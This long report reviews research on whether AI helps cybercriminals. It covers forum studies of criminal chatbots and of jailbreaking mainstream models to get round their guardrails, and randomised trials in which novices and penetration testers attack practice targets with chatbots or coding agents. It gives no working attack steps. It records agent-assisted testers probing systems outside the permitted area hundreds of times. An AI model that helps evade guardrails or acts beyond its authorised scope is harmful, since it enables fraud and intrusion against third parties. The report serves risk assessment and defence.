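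Some of the predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues expect that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more attacks that combine data theft with encryption, enough for security companies to notice. If that doesn't happen, their estimates for that scenario were probably too high. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI, defences and criminal habits will all have changed by then.

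## What forum members have done with AI

Forum members have been able to use ChatGPT since the end of November 2022, so their posts are a check on the experts' guesses about uplift. If AI lets novices commit crimes that used to be beyond them, some novices should be asking about it, boasting about it or selling the results. In the largest search for such posts, Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had helped novices with technical crimes by the end of 2025. It had made more difference to spam and online deception, which members had already partly automated.

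### How researchers searched the forums

The main sample of 97,895 threads runs from November 2022 to 10 December 2025. Many of these threads are not about AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt". None of the 11 AI topics the researchers identified exceeded 100 threads in any month. The researchers read and labelled 3,203 threads by hand. They drew 300 at random and 300 from a sample spread across topics, and used an AI model to find the other 2,603 by searching for talk of vibe coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

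The AI model sorted the threads it flagged into categories, putting 106 under "overcoming a barrier" and 244 under "changing practice". These counts are not a reliable measure of uplift. When the researchers read the threads, they found that about 80% were relevant but the specific category was almost always wrong, so they discarded the categories. The study's findings about who benefits from AI therefore come from two people's reading and have no percentages. The researchers also altered the wording of the posts they quote, to protect members.

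*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) is a smaller study of forums that are harder to join. It covers 163 threads from 21 forums, written by 1,661 people between January and July 2025. Some of the forums, such as Exploit.in and RAMP, vet their members or require an invitation. The security company Flare, which supplied the data and employs Paquette, gains when customers worry about criminal forums, although the study mostly plays down the danger. Flare's search tool returned 12,707 threads, but the researchers discarded nearly all of them as irrelevant or outside their scope, which excluded AI-generated sexual images, automated cryptocurrency trading and bare lists of AI tools.

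### Coding help for people who can already code

Members who got useful code from AI mostly knew how to program already. One had tried ten scripts for summarising e-mails and none did what he wanted, but ChatGPT then wrote one that worked first time. These members split ordinary programming jobs into routine steps and used the chatbot in place of a search engine or a programmers' help site. Most of the success stories came from day jobs and hobbies.

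Several members said novices would get less out of AI because a user has to know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong. One wrote in 2024 that without basic knowledge, "you won't know what part of the code broke".

The researchers found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new software weakness or to make a remote access trojan harder to detect. When someone posted an AI-assisted way to hide malware from security software in early 2025, another member replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could finish the day's work in an hour.

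Novices also had the easier option of using ready-made scripts, which developers sell and then give away once they have become less effective. Hughes and colleagues point out that a new technology can cost more to use than an older one that already fits the business. A novice who persuades a chatbot to write a data-stealing program mainly saves the $75 a week it costs to rent one, but he then has to maintain a program he doesn't understand.

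Experienced programmers are biased judges of whether AI helps beginners, because they gain status from the idea that it works only for experienced people. A Dread user in Dupont and colleagues' study argued that malware needs new ways of thinking, then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job". People are also poor judges of their own productivity. Hughes and colleagues cite a study from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to speed up their work, but took 19% longer with it.

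One experienced member had stopped recommending AI for coding because it made his own skills fade quickly. He said that writing simple, repetitive code had kept him in practice, and he had handed that work to the AI. He still thought AI was good enough for scams where code quality doesn't matter. If he is right, using AI can help an offender in the short term while making him less skilled over time.

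### Chatbots sold to criminals

From 2023, developers advertised chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. They described the models as having no guardrails and often claimed to have trained them on hacking material. Newspapers and security companies widely publicized these products, and many forum members asked for free access.

Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of anyone doing something useful with AI chatbots. Forum members pasted in conversations to show that the chatbot would talk about crime, usually in very general terms, and speculated about the future of hacking. The researchers compare this to other things beginners do to feel like hackers, such as installing an operating system that professionals use. The developers of one much-publicised product shut it down and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said anyone could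 get similar or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT (getting it to ignore its guardrails).

Members of the more exclusive forums were no more impressed. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products mentioned in 50 threads, but 21 of the products came up only once or twice. WormGPT came up most often, with 13 mentions. Experienced members dismissed many of the products as scams or as resold access to a mainstream model. Some also worried that a seller could have built in a way to take whatever the buyer stole. A novice who can't write malware can't easily tell whether a chatbot writes it well.

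### Whether guardrails slowed members down

Mainstream models were better than the criminal products, but they refused many requests. Members reported early success with jailbreaks, then growing frustration from late 2024. Working methods became hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many members turned to open models that they could run on their own computers. A jailbreak keeps working on such a model because the model never changes. But open models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave much worse results. One member of the forum XSS told people who recommended open models that they would "never get even 1%" of what commercial models offered.

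Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails worked fairly well. Determined users could get around them, but the extra cost and effort kept misuse from growing into a large business. Companies can also monitor users through their accounts. Dupont and colleagues found forum members who assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic help the police and warned others to treat every chatbot conversation as if an investigator were listening.

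Guardrails do much less to prevent offenders from getting help with ordinary programming, which needs no jailbreak. They also differ between models. Forum members considered DeepSeek and Grok permissive and Claude difficult, though Dupont and colleagues did not test this. If one capable model has weak guardrails, offenders can use it, so the strength of the others matters less.

The finding that guardrails work is also in tension with the finding that AI doesn't help novices much. Until the end of 2025, novices mostly had to choose between a strong model with guardrails and a weaker one without them. If they failed with either, that shows little about what they could do with a strong model that never refused. The SaferAI risk models assume that attackers have one, so low uptake on forums doesn't refute their estimates.

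### Learning from chatbots, and wanting company

Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence of novices learning successfully from criminal chatbots, even though a patient, anonymous chatbot might seem a good teacher for someone who gets only contempt on a forum. They explain this partly through social learning, since newcomers want to belong to a community as well as acquire its knowledge. One member, complaining about AI-written replies at the end of 2025, said, "I come here for human interaction".

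Several forum owners tried to revive interest in their sites with AI features, including chatbots that expanded on news bulletins, but some members called the results garbage. Other people posted long AI-written explanations of basic topics to build their reputations. Dupont and colleagues also found complaints that AI was lowering the quality of what members shared. AI may have made it harder for newcomers who still rely on forums to find good advice.

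However, forum posts from 2025 come from people who still want a forum. Members complained that traffic was falling, which they blamed on the AI summaries in Google's search results. The posts are good evidence that the remaining members value each other's company, but much weaker evidence about teenagers who started with a chatbot and never joined.

Chatbots may be more useful for practice than for instruction. Some members in Dupont and colleagues' study discussed rehearsing with a chatbot before trying to trick a particular organisation's staff. A novice can't easily practise this on real people without raising suspicion. The researchers report the idea but not whether rehearsing made anyone better at tricking people.

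### Spam, search rankings and small schemes

Forum members adopted AI most in get-rich-quick schemes. Many run websites full of cheaply produced articles, raise them in Google's rankings and earn money from advertisements. Each page earns very little, so they had already automated as much as they could. From 2024 they complained that their income was falling because people were asking chatbots or reading Google's summaries instead of clicking on links. They responded by using AI to produce more pages.

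Others sold AI-written e-books, a trade in which members often talked of making only a few hundred dollars a week. Some tried to get chatbots to recommend their brands by planting mentions on sites that the chatbots draw on. Most of this still took a lot of manual work. People copied text in and out of documents, rewrote it to sound human and checked that search engines had not penalized their sites.

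These schemes resemble that of the hypothetical scammer who reached 5.5 times as many victims once AI shortened his approaches, but unlike him, the people running them have competitors. Thousands of people can fill websites with AI text, so spam can grow a great deal while each spammer earns no more than before, as in the crowded market for booters. Much of this activity is also legal, so it is weak evidence about serious crime.

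### Romance fraud and harassment

Members who pretend to be someone else for money used AI to talk with more victims at once, to make conversations with a few victims more convincing, and to create fake material to pass identity checks on social media. In early 2025, one member described using a cloned voice to answer victims in real time and, in rare cases, making live video calls with a false face. He had started with simpler fakes and paid for better equipment as he earned more.

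Others doubted that many people could copy such successes. In a 2023 discussion of AI-generated influencers, one member predicted that if 5,000 people on the forum tried it, 4,995 would fail. Some romance fraudsters complained in later posts that lonely people were turning to chatbots instead, or had grown suspicious of anything that seemed automated. A few recommended advertising a real woman and charging more.

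Hughes and colleagues saw hardly any first-hand discussion of using fake voices or video against companies. Members mostly repeated news stories, and the researchers suspect that more professional groups do this. The threads from closed forums fit that suspicion. On Exploit.in, a seller offered an AI system that would phone victims in several languages and talk to them like a real person. Dupont and colleagues also found members designing call-centre software that suggests arguments to a human scammer during the call. An advertisement doesn't prove that a product works, but these sellers were addressing a real shortage, since the dark web markets of the 2010s offered no persuasive callers.

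AI replaced skill most clearly in harassment. In 2023 a member charged $1 to turn a photograph of any woman into a fake nude, or $75 for 90 pictures. The customer needed no skill. Hughes and colleagues think people paid for this because guardrails made it hard to do themselves, and suggest that researchers could track the price as a rough measure of how well guardrails work. In early 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, could make sexualised images of real people without such a service.

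*AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's summary of the research, lists two uses of AI among the most successful. One is running social media bots that harass women and make money from fraud, and the other is hiding the patterns that security staff look for. Scam messages written from one template are easy to block, and varying the wording makes them harder to catch. Hughes and colleagues regard AI-assisted harassment as a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

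### Little automation of routine work

Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion on these forums of using AI agents to manage servers, run botnets or booters, or cash out. Tedious administration of this kind limits how far many criminal businesses can grow, so it seems an obvious job for agents, but nobody on the forums seemed to be selling such a service either. The main exception was social media bots, which still needed a person to stop the platforms from banning them.

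Members of Exploit.in were keener on AI. In March 2025 several asked for an AI section on the forum, and the administrators created one. One member said that even one or two AI tools often "significantly reduce the routine". These members are probably more skilled than those on open forums, so their enthusiasm would fit the view that AI helps people who already know what they are doing. But the thread was a request for an AI section, so it attracted people who liked AI.

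### What Dread members mentioned

Sundriyal and colleagues searched their nine boards on Dread for 32 AI-related expressions. Of about 373,000 posts and comments, 1,102 contained at least one, and only 83 of those dated from before ChatGPT's release.

| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage's content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical capability (the hacking board) | 682 | 1.04% |
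| Sharing techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Obtaining stolen data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Forging identity documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Exploiting banks (execution) | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering and cash-out (extraction) | 5 | 0.04% |

The small size of the banking and laundering boards doesn't explain why their members mentioned AI so rarely. If they had mentioned it as often as people on the hacking board, there would have been about 185 mentions instead of eight. Even at the much lower rate of the boards for sharing techniques, there would have been about 30. The first mention on the banking board came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first on the laundering board came after 27 months.

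Mentions do not measure use, so these counts don't show that AI helps with hacking and not with moving money. Someone who asks what ChatGPT is or complains about it may produce one mention, while someone who uses it every day to write scam messages may produce one or none. The count also includes 109 matches for five criminal chatbots. A keyword search would record even a warning as interest, such as a post Dupont and colleagues quote from Dread that names WormGPT and FraudGPT only to warn people off them.

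After ChatGPT's release, posts that mentioned AI on the stolen-data boards drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. There was no real difference on the hacking board. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that AI was still a novelty among people who trade stolen cards but had become an ordinary subject among hackers. If so, members of the hacking board could use AI more over time while talking about it less.

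The researchers say they can't tell whether the low numbers on the last two boards reflect a real limit, a delay, or the way people there talk about their work. If AI does become useful for the later stages of fraud, they expect to see it first on the laundering board, where members already discuss problems at length.

### If successful users keep quiet

All of this evidence depends on people posting about what works. One forum member discussing AI influencers thought the few who succeed wouldn't do so, because they would "never want to attract any attention to themselves". Dupont and colleagues also warn that members may share common knowledge but keep what is valuable to themselves, and add that some posters are undercover security analysts.

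Rare successes are also easy to miss. If one thread in 1,000 described a novice succeeding with AI, a random sample of 300 threads would include no such thread about 74% of the time. The flagged threads and the 20,000 extra discussions make it much less likely that Hughes and colleagues missed a common experience, but they could still have missed a rare one.

Their main reply is that a market would have appeared for any methods that worked. Anyone who could show a reliable way to turn novices into hackers would also have gained a reputation. AI was a fashionable selling point, so sellers had good reason to mention it. Where AI did help, in spam and romance fraud, members discussed it at length. Dupont similarly argues in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* that sellers are unlikely to hide the use of AI in their products. He suggests tracking how many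 products claim to use it, but acknowledges that these claims don't directly measure adoption.

The lack of a market for criminal AI products is strong evidence against the idea that a transformative one was circulating on open forums by 2025. It is weaker evidence against the idea that members were getting real help from ordinary chatbots, because that help would leave little to sell. Hughes and colleagues describe members who asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human. Others told them to use the AI companies' own tools, which were legal and already did much of the job, so no market developed.

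A drop in posts is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either that members moved on to something else or that a method became routine. Talk about criminal chatbots declined after early 2024, and discussions about jailbreaking mainstream models largely replaced it. Talk about writing articles with AI also declined, but the researchers suggest that this was because members had worked out how to do it and no longer needed to discuss it.

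Reports from outside the forums suggest that AI is used in fraud more than forum posts indicate. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. Victims may be wrong about whether AI was involved, and the offenders may never have used Dread. Still, eight mentions on the banking and laundering boards over eight years would be a poor measure of a problem that large.

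*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) is based on workshops with 43 experts who deal with abuse on online platforms. The workshops covered subjects such as scams, harassment and extremism. The experts thought that AI had made harmful content easier to create and greatly increased the speed and scale of attacks. Most of the researchers work at Google, which sells AI and has to police its own platforms. The finding is compatible with the forum evidence, because producing a fake image or a scam message is a very different task from breaking into a network.

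Companies that sell protection have more to gain from alarming findings. Dupont and colleagues criticise a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management which claimed that 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled, and which experienced security professionals quickly debunked. They give more weight to early evidence from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency intelligence company, that AI tools make online scams larger and more profitable. Chainalysis also has a commercial interest, but payments can reveal successes that nobody posts about, so they complement forum data well. It is harder to tell from payments whether AI caused the higher profits or the most profitable scammers were the first to buy AI tools.

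### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. They describe January 2026 as a turning point, when members began to adopt Anthropic's Claude for vibe coding in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate software companies. Members used it overwhelmingly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and seldom for attack tools. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and more members found that AI had left them with code that was hard to maintain.

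The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier years. The researchers read 575 threads from the extended sample, 548 of which an AI model had flagged as relevant. Flagged threads had overrepresented vibe coding in the earlier period, and the same bias could exaggerate how widely Claude had spread.

Some of the previously missing signs appeared. Members advertised and asked for AI "skills", and sold services such as removing AI companies' watermarks from images. Agents began to take over dull maintenance work and run bots. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, which the researchers attribute to AI companies' success in blocking simpler ones. There was also more cheating, usually by people selling access to Claude that they didn't have.

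Hughes and colleagues also revised their own summary. In the version accepted for the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, they described early adoption of AI in "trivial forms of fraud". They later dropped the word "trivial" and added that AI is having a disruptive effect mainly on logistics and automation, especially in bot farming and in writing the messages that begin a scam. They still see this as an expansion of the existing service economy rather than a break with it.

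AI may also bring skilled people into cybercrime by putting programmers out of work. Forum members reported falling prices for software work and a shortage of freelance jobs, which they blamed on AI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's largest effect on cybercrime could eventually come from unemployed programmers who turn to fraud. These programmers would already have the skills that novices lack, but the researchers have no evidence yet that this is happening on any scale.

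In a typical thread from 2026, someone had finished a piece of software with AI's help but couldn't make money from it. For people who could already program, AI had only saved time. It let others build software they couldn't have built before, but they still had to find customers in a market where everyone else had the same tools.

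## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Researchers who read forum posts rarely find out about people who tried AI and failed, or who succeeded and kept quiet. In a trial, researchers give everyone the same task and record every result. If the trial is randomised, they also choose at random who can use AI. The two groups should then differ only by chance in skill, patience and everything else, so if the gap in their results is too large to be chance, AI probably caused it.

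### What a trial measures and leaves out

Researchers usually let one group use search engines and other ordinary websites, and let the other use an AI model as well. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift for those people, that task and that AI model. A trial mainly helps estimate one of the four inputs in the SaferAI risk models, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the researchers also record how long the task takes, they can roughly estimate how many attempts a person could make in a week.

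Researchers recruit participants, often pay them, and give them a target they are allowed to attack. Participants don't have to risk arrest, find a victim or turn stolen data into money, as a novice criminal would. Most newcomers to Hack Forums soon left, and a trial can't show whether AI would have kept them interested. Its results apply best to people held back by a lack of skill.

Participants in a trial also usually work alone for a few hours, without help that a real novice might have, such as a friend who can code or a seller who rents out finished tools. If a novice could rent a suitable program, a trial that compares AI only with a search engine will overstate what AI adds. The lack of practice could bias the result either way, because after three months of practice the same person would be better at hacking without AI but also better at using AI.

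For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials in cybersecurity and other fields. The difficulties these people faced included AI models that change quickly, participants who vary in how well they use AI, and a baseline that shifts as AI spreads. It is hard to keep a group away from AI when search engines display AI answers, and anyone in that group who uses AI anyway makes the uplift look smaller. Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have AI, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and people who know they don't have it may not try as hard.

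### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported an early trial with 62 volunteers who worked at Meta. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the other half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Each person spent an hour on a practice target without AI, then an hour on a similar target with Llama 3 405B, a Meta model.

With AI, the less experienced half completed 22% more phases of the attack than without it, and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and nobody in the less experienced half finished all the phases, with or without AI. Where AI did help the less experienced participants finish a phase faster, it saved them little time.

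Everyone used the AI second, so practice in the first hour may have improved the results with AI. Time pressure may have worsened those results, because some sessions ran into people's meetings. AI has since advanced so much that the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a larger trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges in network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

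The participants represented attackers below expert level. RAND grouped them by skill and compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in computer security. Half of all participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges, according to RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

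The main test was whether people could complete three attack chains, each of which ran from the start of an attack to its end.

| Effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Time taken by people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody succeeded, with or without AI | Almost nobody succeeded, with or without AI |

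The estimates for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the novices' gain in speed.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every task. This matters because many forum newcomers leave after one or two posts, and a person who gets past the first obstacle may be more willing to face the next one. However, RAND's participants had signed up for a study, so they may have been more likely to persist than a teenager learning at home.

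Progress on early steps also does little to help people complete an attack if a later step stops nearly everyone. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future trials focus on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

Guardrails slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those people (about one in five of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The SaferAI estimates are for AI without guardrails, so the trial, like the forum evidence, can't refute them.

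### What "not statistically significant" means

A difference between groups is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Researchers usually take "rarely" to mean less than 5% of the time. A difference can fall short of significance either because AI has no effect or because the trial was too small to detect the effect.

Suppose 8 of 40 novices finish without AI and 15 of another 40 finish with it. The completion rates are 20% and 37.5%, a gap close to the one RAND found on its easiest chain. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points lower with AI to 37 points higher. These invented results would not be statistically significant. They would be consistent both with an AI model that doesn't help and with one that more than doubles the number of novices who finish.

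Researchers would need about 95 novices in each group, or 190 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 38%. RAND's trial had only 157 people across all skill levels. Its result for the easiest chain is therefore weak evidence that AI helped novices, and even weaker evidence that AI did not. The 18-point rise may also overstate the effect, because RAND tested several chains and skill groups, and the largest of several uncertain estimates is often too high by chance.

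The results on the harder chains are more informative. Nearly everyone with AI still failed, so the chatbots of 2025 did not enable most novices to complete them in the time available. But a small trial can't rule out rare successes. Even if all of the roughly 78 people with AI had failed, the true success rate could have been as high as 4%, which would mean nearly 400 successes among 10,000 similar people.

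Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, got a clearer result by counting the steps people completed instead of whole attacks. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks that a script kiddie might realistically try. Some worked with code written by AI models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet. People with the AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks.

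The evidence is less firm than that interval suggests. When the researchers instead calculated an effect for each task and combined the eight results, they estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would do better than a person without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% expected if the code had no effect, so that result was not statistically significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about what AI causes. Che and colleagues' average gain would probably not meet that threshold, since its interval implies that chance alone would produce a gain that large about 3% of the time.

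People who get one step further with AI may still not complete an attack. The comparison also leaves out paid tools and help from forums. That omission matters more here than in most trials, because a script kiddie who gets a working script from an AI model instead of a forum may be no more capable than before.

### Finishing more often or only sooner

In any trial with a time limit, a gain in speed can look like a gain in ability. Suppose a woman needs 12 hours to solve a challenge alone and 6 hours with AI. In an 8-hour trial, she fails without AI and succeeds with it, so AI seems to have given her an ability she lacked. Given a weekend, she would have succeeded either way. Someone who could never solve the challenge alone could get the same results in the trial, but AI would make a much bigger difference to what that person could do.

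RAND's figures on speed have a different problem, because they cover only people who completed a challenge. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, they were probably slower than the others and raised the average time with AI. AI could then have saved people who would have finished anyway more time than the trial suggests. Excluding the people who failed also undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, since those who finished with AI and those who finished without it may no longer be similar.

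RAND's trial doesn't establish whether AI affected completion or mainly speed. Among novices, both estimates favoured AI but were too uncertain to rule out chance. The results on the harder chains are consistent with AI mostly helping with the easier parts, as Meta's trial also suggested. But helping people get started does more than save them time if they would otherwise have given up at the first question.

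### Penetration testers with a coding agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) found much larger effects, with more experienced people and newer AI. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which an organisation allows someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They matched the participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to have AI. Comparing each person with someone similar makes a small trial more informative.

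Each participant spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network. They could reach the network's outer zone from outside, but had to break in further to reach its internal zones. The AI group used Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands itself, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model. The researchers chose this combination partly because it rarely refused requests during authorised testing, so guardrails affected the result much less than in RAND's trial.

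Participants reported each security weakness they had demonstrated as a separate "finding". Experts scored the severity of each finding from 1 to 8. The researchers also let the agent attack the same network alone for the same length of time.

| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
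| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Produced findings in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both more findings and a higher score. Chance would produce such a consistent difference less than once in 1,000 trials, which meets even the stricter standard for new claims. People with the agent also averaged more findings in the two most severe categories, with 9.4 compared with 4.1 for people without it.

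Some of the gain came from the agent being able to test more things in eight hours. But AI users also got into the internal network far more often, a hard step that most people without AI never managed. Some of those people might have managed it with more time, but it is still hard to explain the result as faster work on steps that were already easy.

The participants were not novices. In each group of 20, three people had extensive experience of real tests, ten had done sustained independent work, six had an established background and one had practical project experience. All 40 got a foothold in the outer zone, with or without AI. The study therefore shows what an agent adds for people who can already break into a system, but not whether a novice would have got that far.

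The comparison may also exaggerate how much worse people perform without AI. In a separate survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, mostly in China, Yu and colleagues found that 159 had used AI for that work in the previous year. If the trial's participants had similar habits, some people in the group without AI had lost a tool they relied on. They might have done better if they had never used it, because relying on AI may weaken people's own skills, as the forum member felt was happening to his coding.

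Even with experienced users, the agent made many mistakes. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings that AI users submitted, because the evidence did not support them or they were not separate weaknesses. AI users also tried 505 times to test systems outside the permitted area, compared with 8 times for the other group. A professional who did this could lose a client, and although a criminal has no permitted area, aimless activity across a network could alert its defenders.

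### How far the agent got alone

Working alone, the agent produced more findings than the average person in either group, but none in the internal network. It kept working on one application in the outer zone and never moved on to a better route. This was a single run, so a second attempt might have gone differently.

People helped the agent by telling it where to look. All 20 AI users began by giving it the whole task, but they then intervened 1,131 times in total, and almost half of those interventions specified what to do next. One participant told the agent to leave the application it was stuck on and try another, and the agent eventually got into the internal network. Of the 13 AI users who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application.

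Persistence also mattered. In one session the agent reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to look more widely, and it found a way in. Another participant received a similar report and stopped. Deciding whether to continue didn't require advanced programming skills, although experience may have helped participants judge whether the agent had stopped too soon. A novice who trusts the agent completely could quit when persisting would have worked.

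Two people without AI reached internal networks through a gateway that no AI user managed to exploit. The group without AI also made 16 distinct findings that the AI group missed, 11 of them in the two most severe categories.

### Whether novices or skilled users gain more

| Trial | AI | Less skilled participants | More skilled participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan and colleagues | Llama 3 405B as a chatbot | 22% more phases, not significant | 6% fewer phases, not significant |
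| Aguirre and colleagues | Chatbots from 2025 | 18 points higher on the easiest chain | 5 points higher on the easiest chain |
| Che and colleagues | AI-written code from mid-2025 | 0.88 of a step further | Not tested |
| Yu and colleagues | A coding agent in 2026 | No novices took part | 15.3 findings instead of 5.6 |

In both trials that compared skill groups, the less skilled participants appeared to gain more. Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers benefited most. Among people who worked both with and without the AI's code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the best performers. Part of that improvement may be luck, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time even without help.

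Skilled people also have less room to improve on an easy task. If 90% of them can already finish it, AI can add at most 10 percentage points. On a hard task, AI may help skilled people more than novices, because a skilled person may need help with only one step and a novice with all of them. That would explain why experienced testers gained so much in Yu and colleagues' study, while RAND's novices gained almost nothing on the harder chains. But Yu and colleagues also used newer AI that could do the work itself, so skill may not be the main reason for the difference.

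Hacking competitions provide more evidence, though teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a contest in which about 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Teams that bring an AI agent to a competition may be more motivated or better prepared than the others, which could explain part of the difference.

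*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 41 people at a 24-hour university contest and analysed their conversations with an AI assistant. People with more expertise gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results. Beginners often repeated a request, hoping for a better answer. The researchers concluded that poor prompts and missing context held teams back more than the AI's reasoning did.

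Some people who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot achieved competitive scores. Tang and colleagues measured experience with AI by how many security challenges a person said they had solved with it, so these people were hardly beginners, and their scores may not show that skill with AI is replacing skill in hacking. A few participants with little or no hacking knowledge used the assistant to learn missing concepts and then solved challenges they could not otherwise have attempted. This is closer to teaching than most of what the trials measured, although only a later test without AI could show what they had learned.

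*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory procedure, compared with 6.6% of those without it, although AI users tended to get further through the steps.

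### How quickly the results go out of date

A trial takes months to organise, run and publish, and AI companies release new models in the meantime. Four new frontier models launched during one trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). RAND published its trial results in May 2026, but the participants had used the chatbots available in August 2025.

The way people use AI changed as well. RAND's participants had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out themselves, and they got stuck if they could not tell which part had gone wrong. An agent can run the commands, read the errors and try again. When RAND later gave the same challenges to agents, they solved every one in under an hour. The trial is still useful evidence about novices who work with a chatbot, but novices in late 2026 can use an agent instead.

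## When AI agents do the technical work themselves

A novice who can hand a whole attack to an agent doesn't need to learn how the attack works, just as the woman who used an agent to build the choir website never learned to build one. If novices can do this, research on how people learn cybercrime may be a poor guide to what they will do next.

This argument has four premises:

1. Agents can complete the technical steps of an attack.
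2. Novices can direct them.
3. Novices can obtain them.
4. The steps that remain do not prevent harm.

All four conditions have to be true of the same agent and the same kind of target. An agent that can break into a bank doesn't help a novice who can't get access to the agent. It also matters less that anyone can download an agent if that agent fails against ordinary defences.

Delegation could also affect more people than teaching would. In the invented forum of 1,000 newcomers, removing the skill obstacle helped only the 15 who were stuck, which raised the number who progressed from 5 to 20. The 80 who had settled for easy tools did not want to learn anything harder, but they were willing to rent a booter, and instructing an agent might be just as easy. If a quarter of them used an agent to commit a more serious crime, the total would rise to 40.

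### Why RAND changed its assessment

In RAND's trial, people using the chatbots of August 2025 almost never completed the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, which were publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had eight hours for the harder ones. Model usage for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total.

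The researchers gave the agent instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only to deal with frozen processes. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do tasks that had defeated even technical people the year before. A script kiddie used to need a skilled programmer to prepare the code for an attack, even one on a known weakness. The agent can now write and run that code. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

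The models RAND tested were newer than those in the trial, and they could act for themselves instead of advising a person. RAND's results can't separate the effects of these changes, so they don't show how much a better chatbot alone would have helped. This hardly matters for the replacement argument, because a novice can now use a newer model that also acts for itself.

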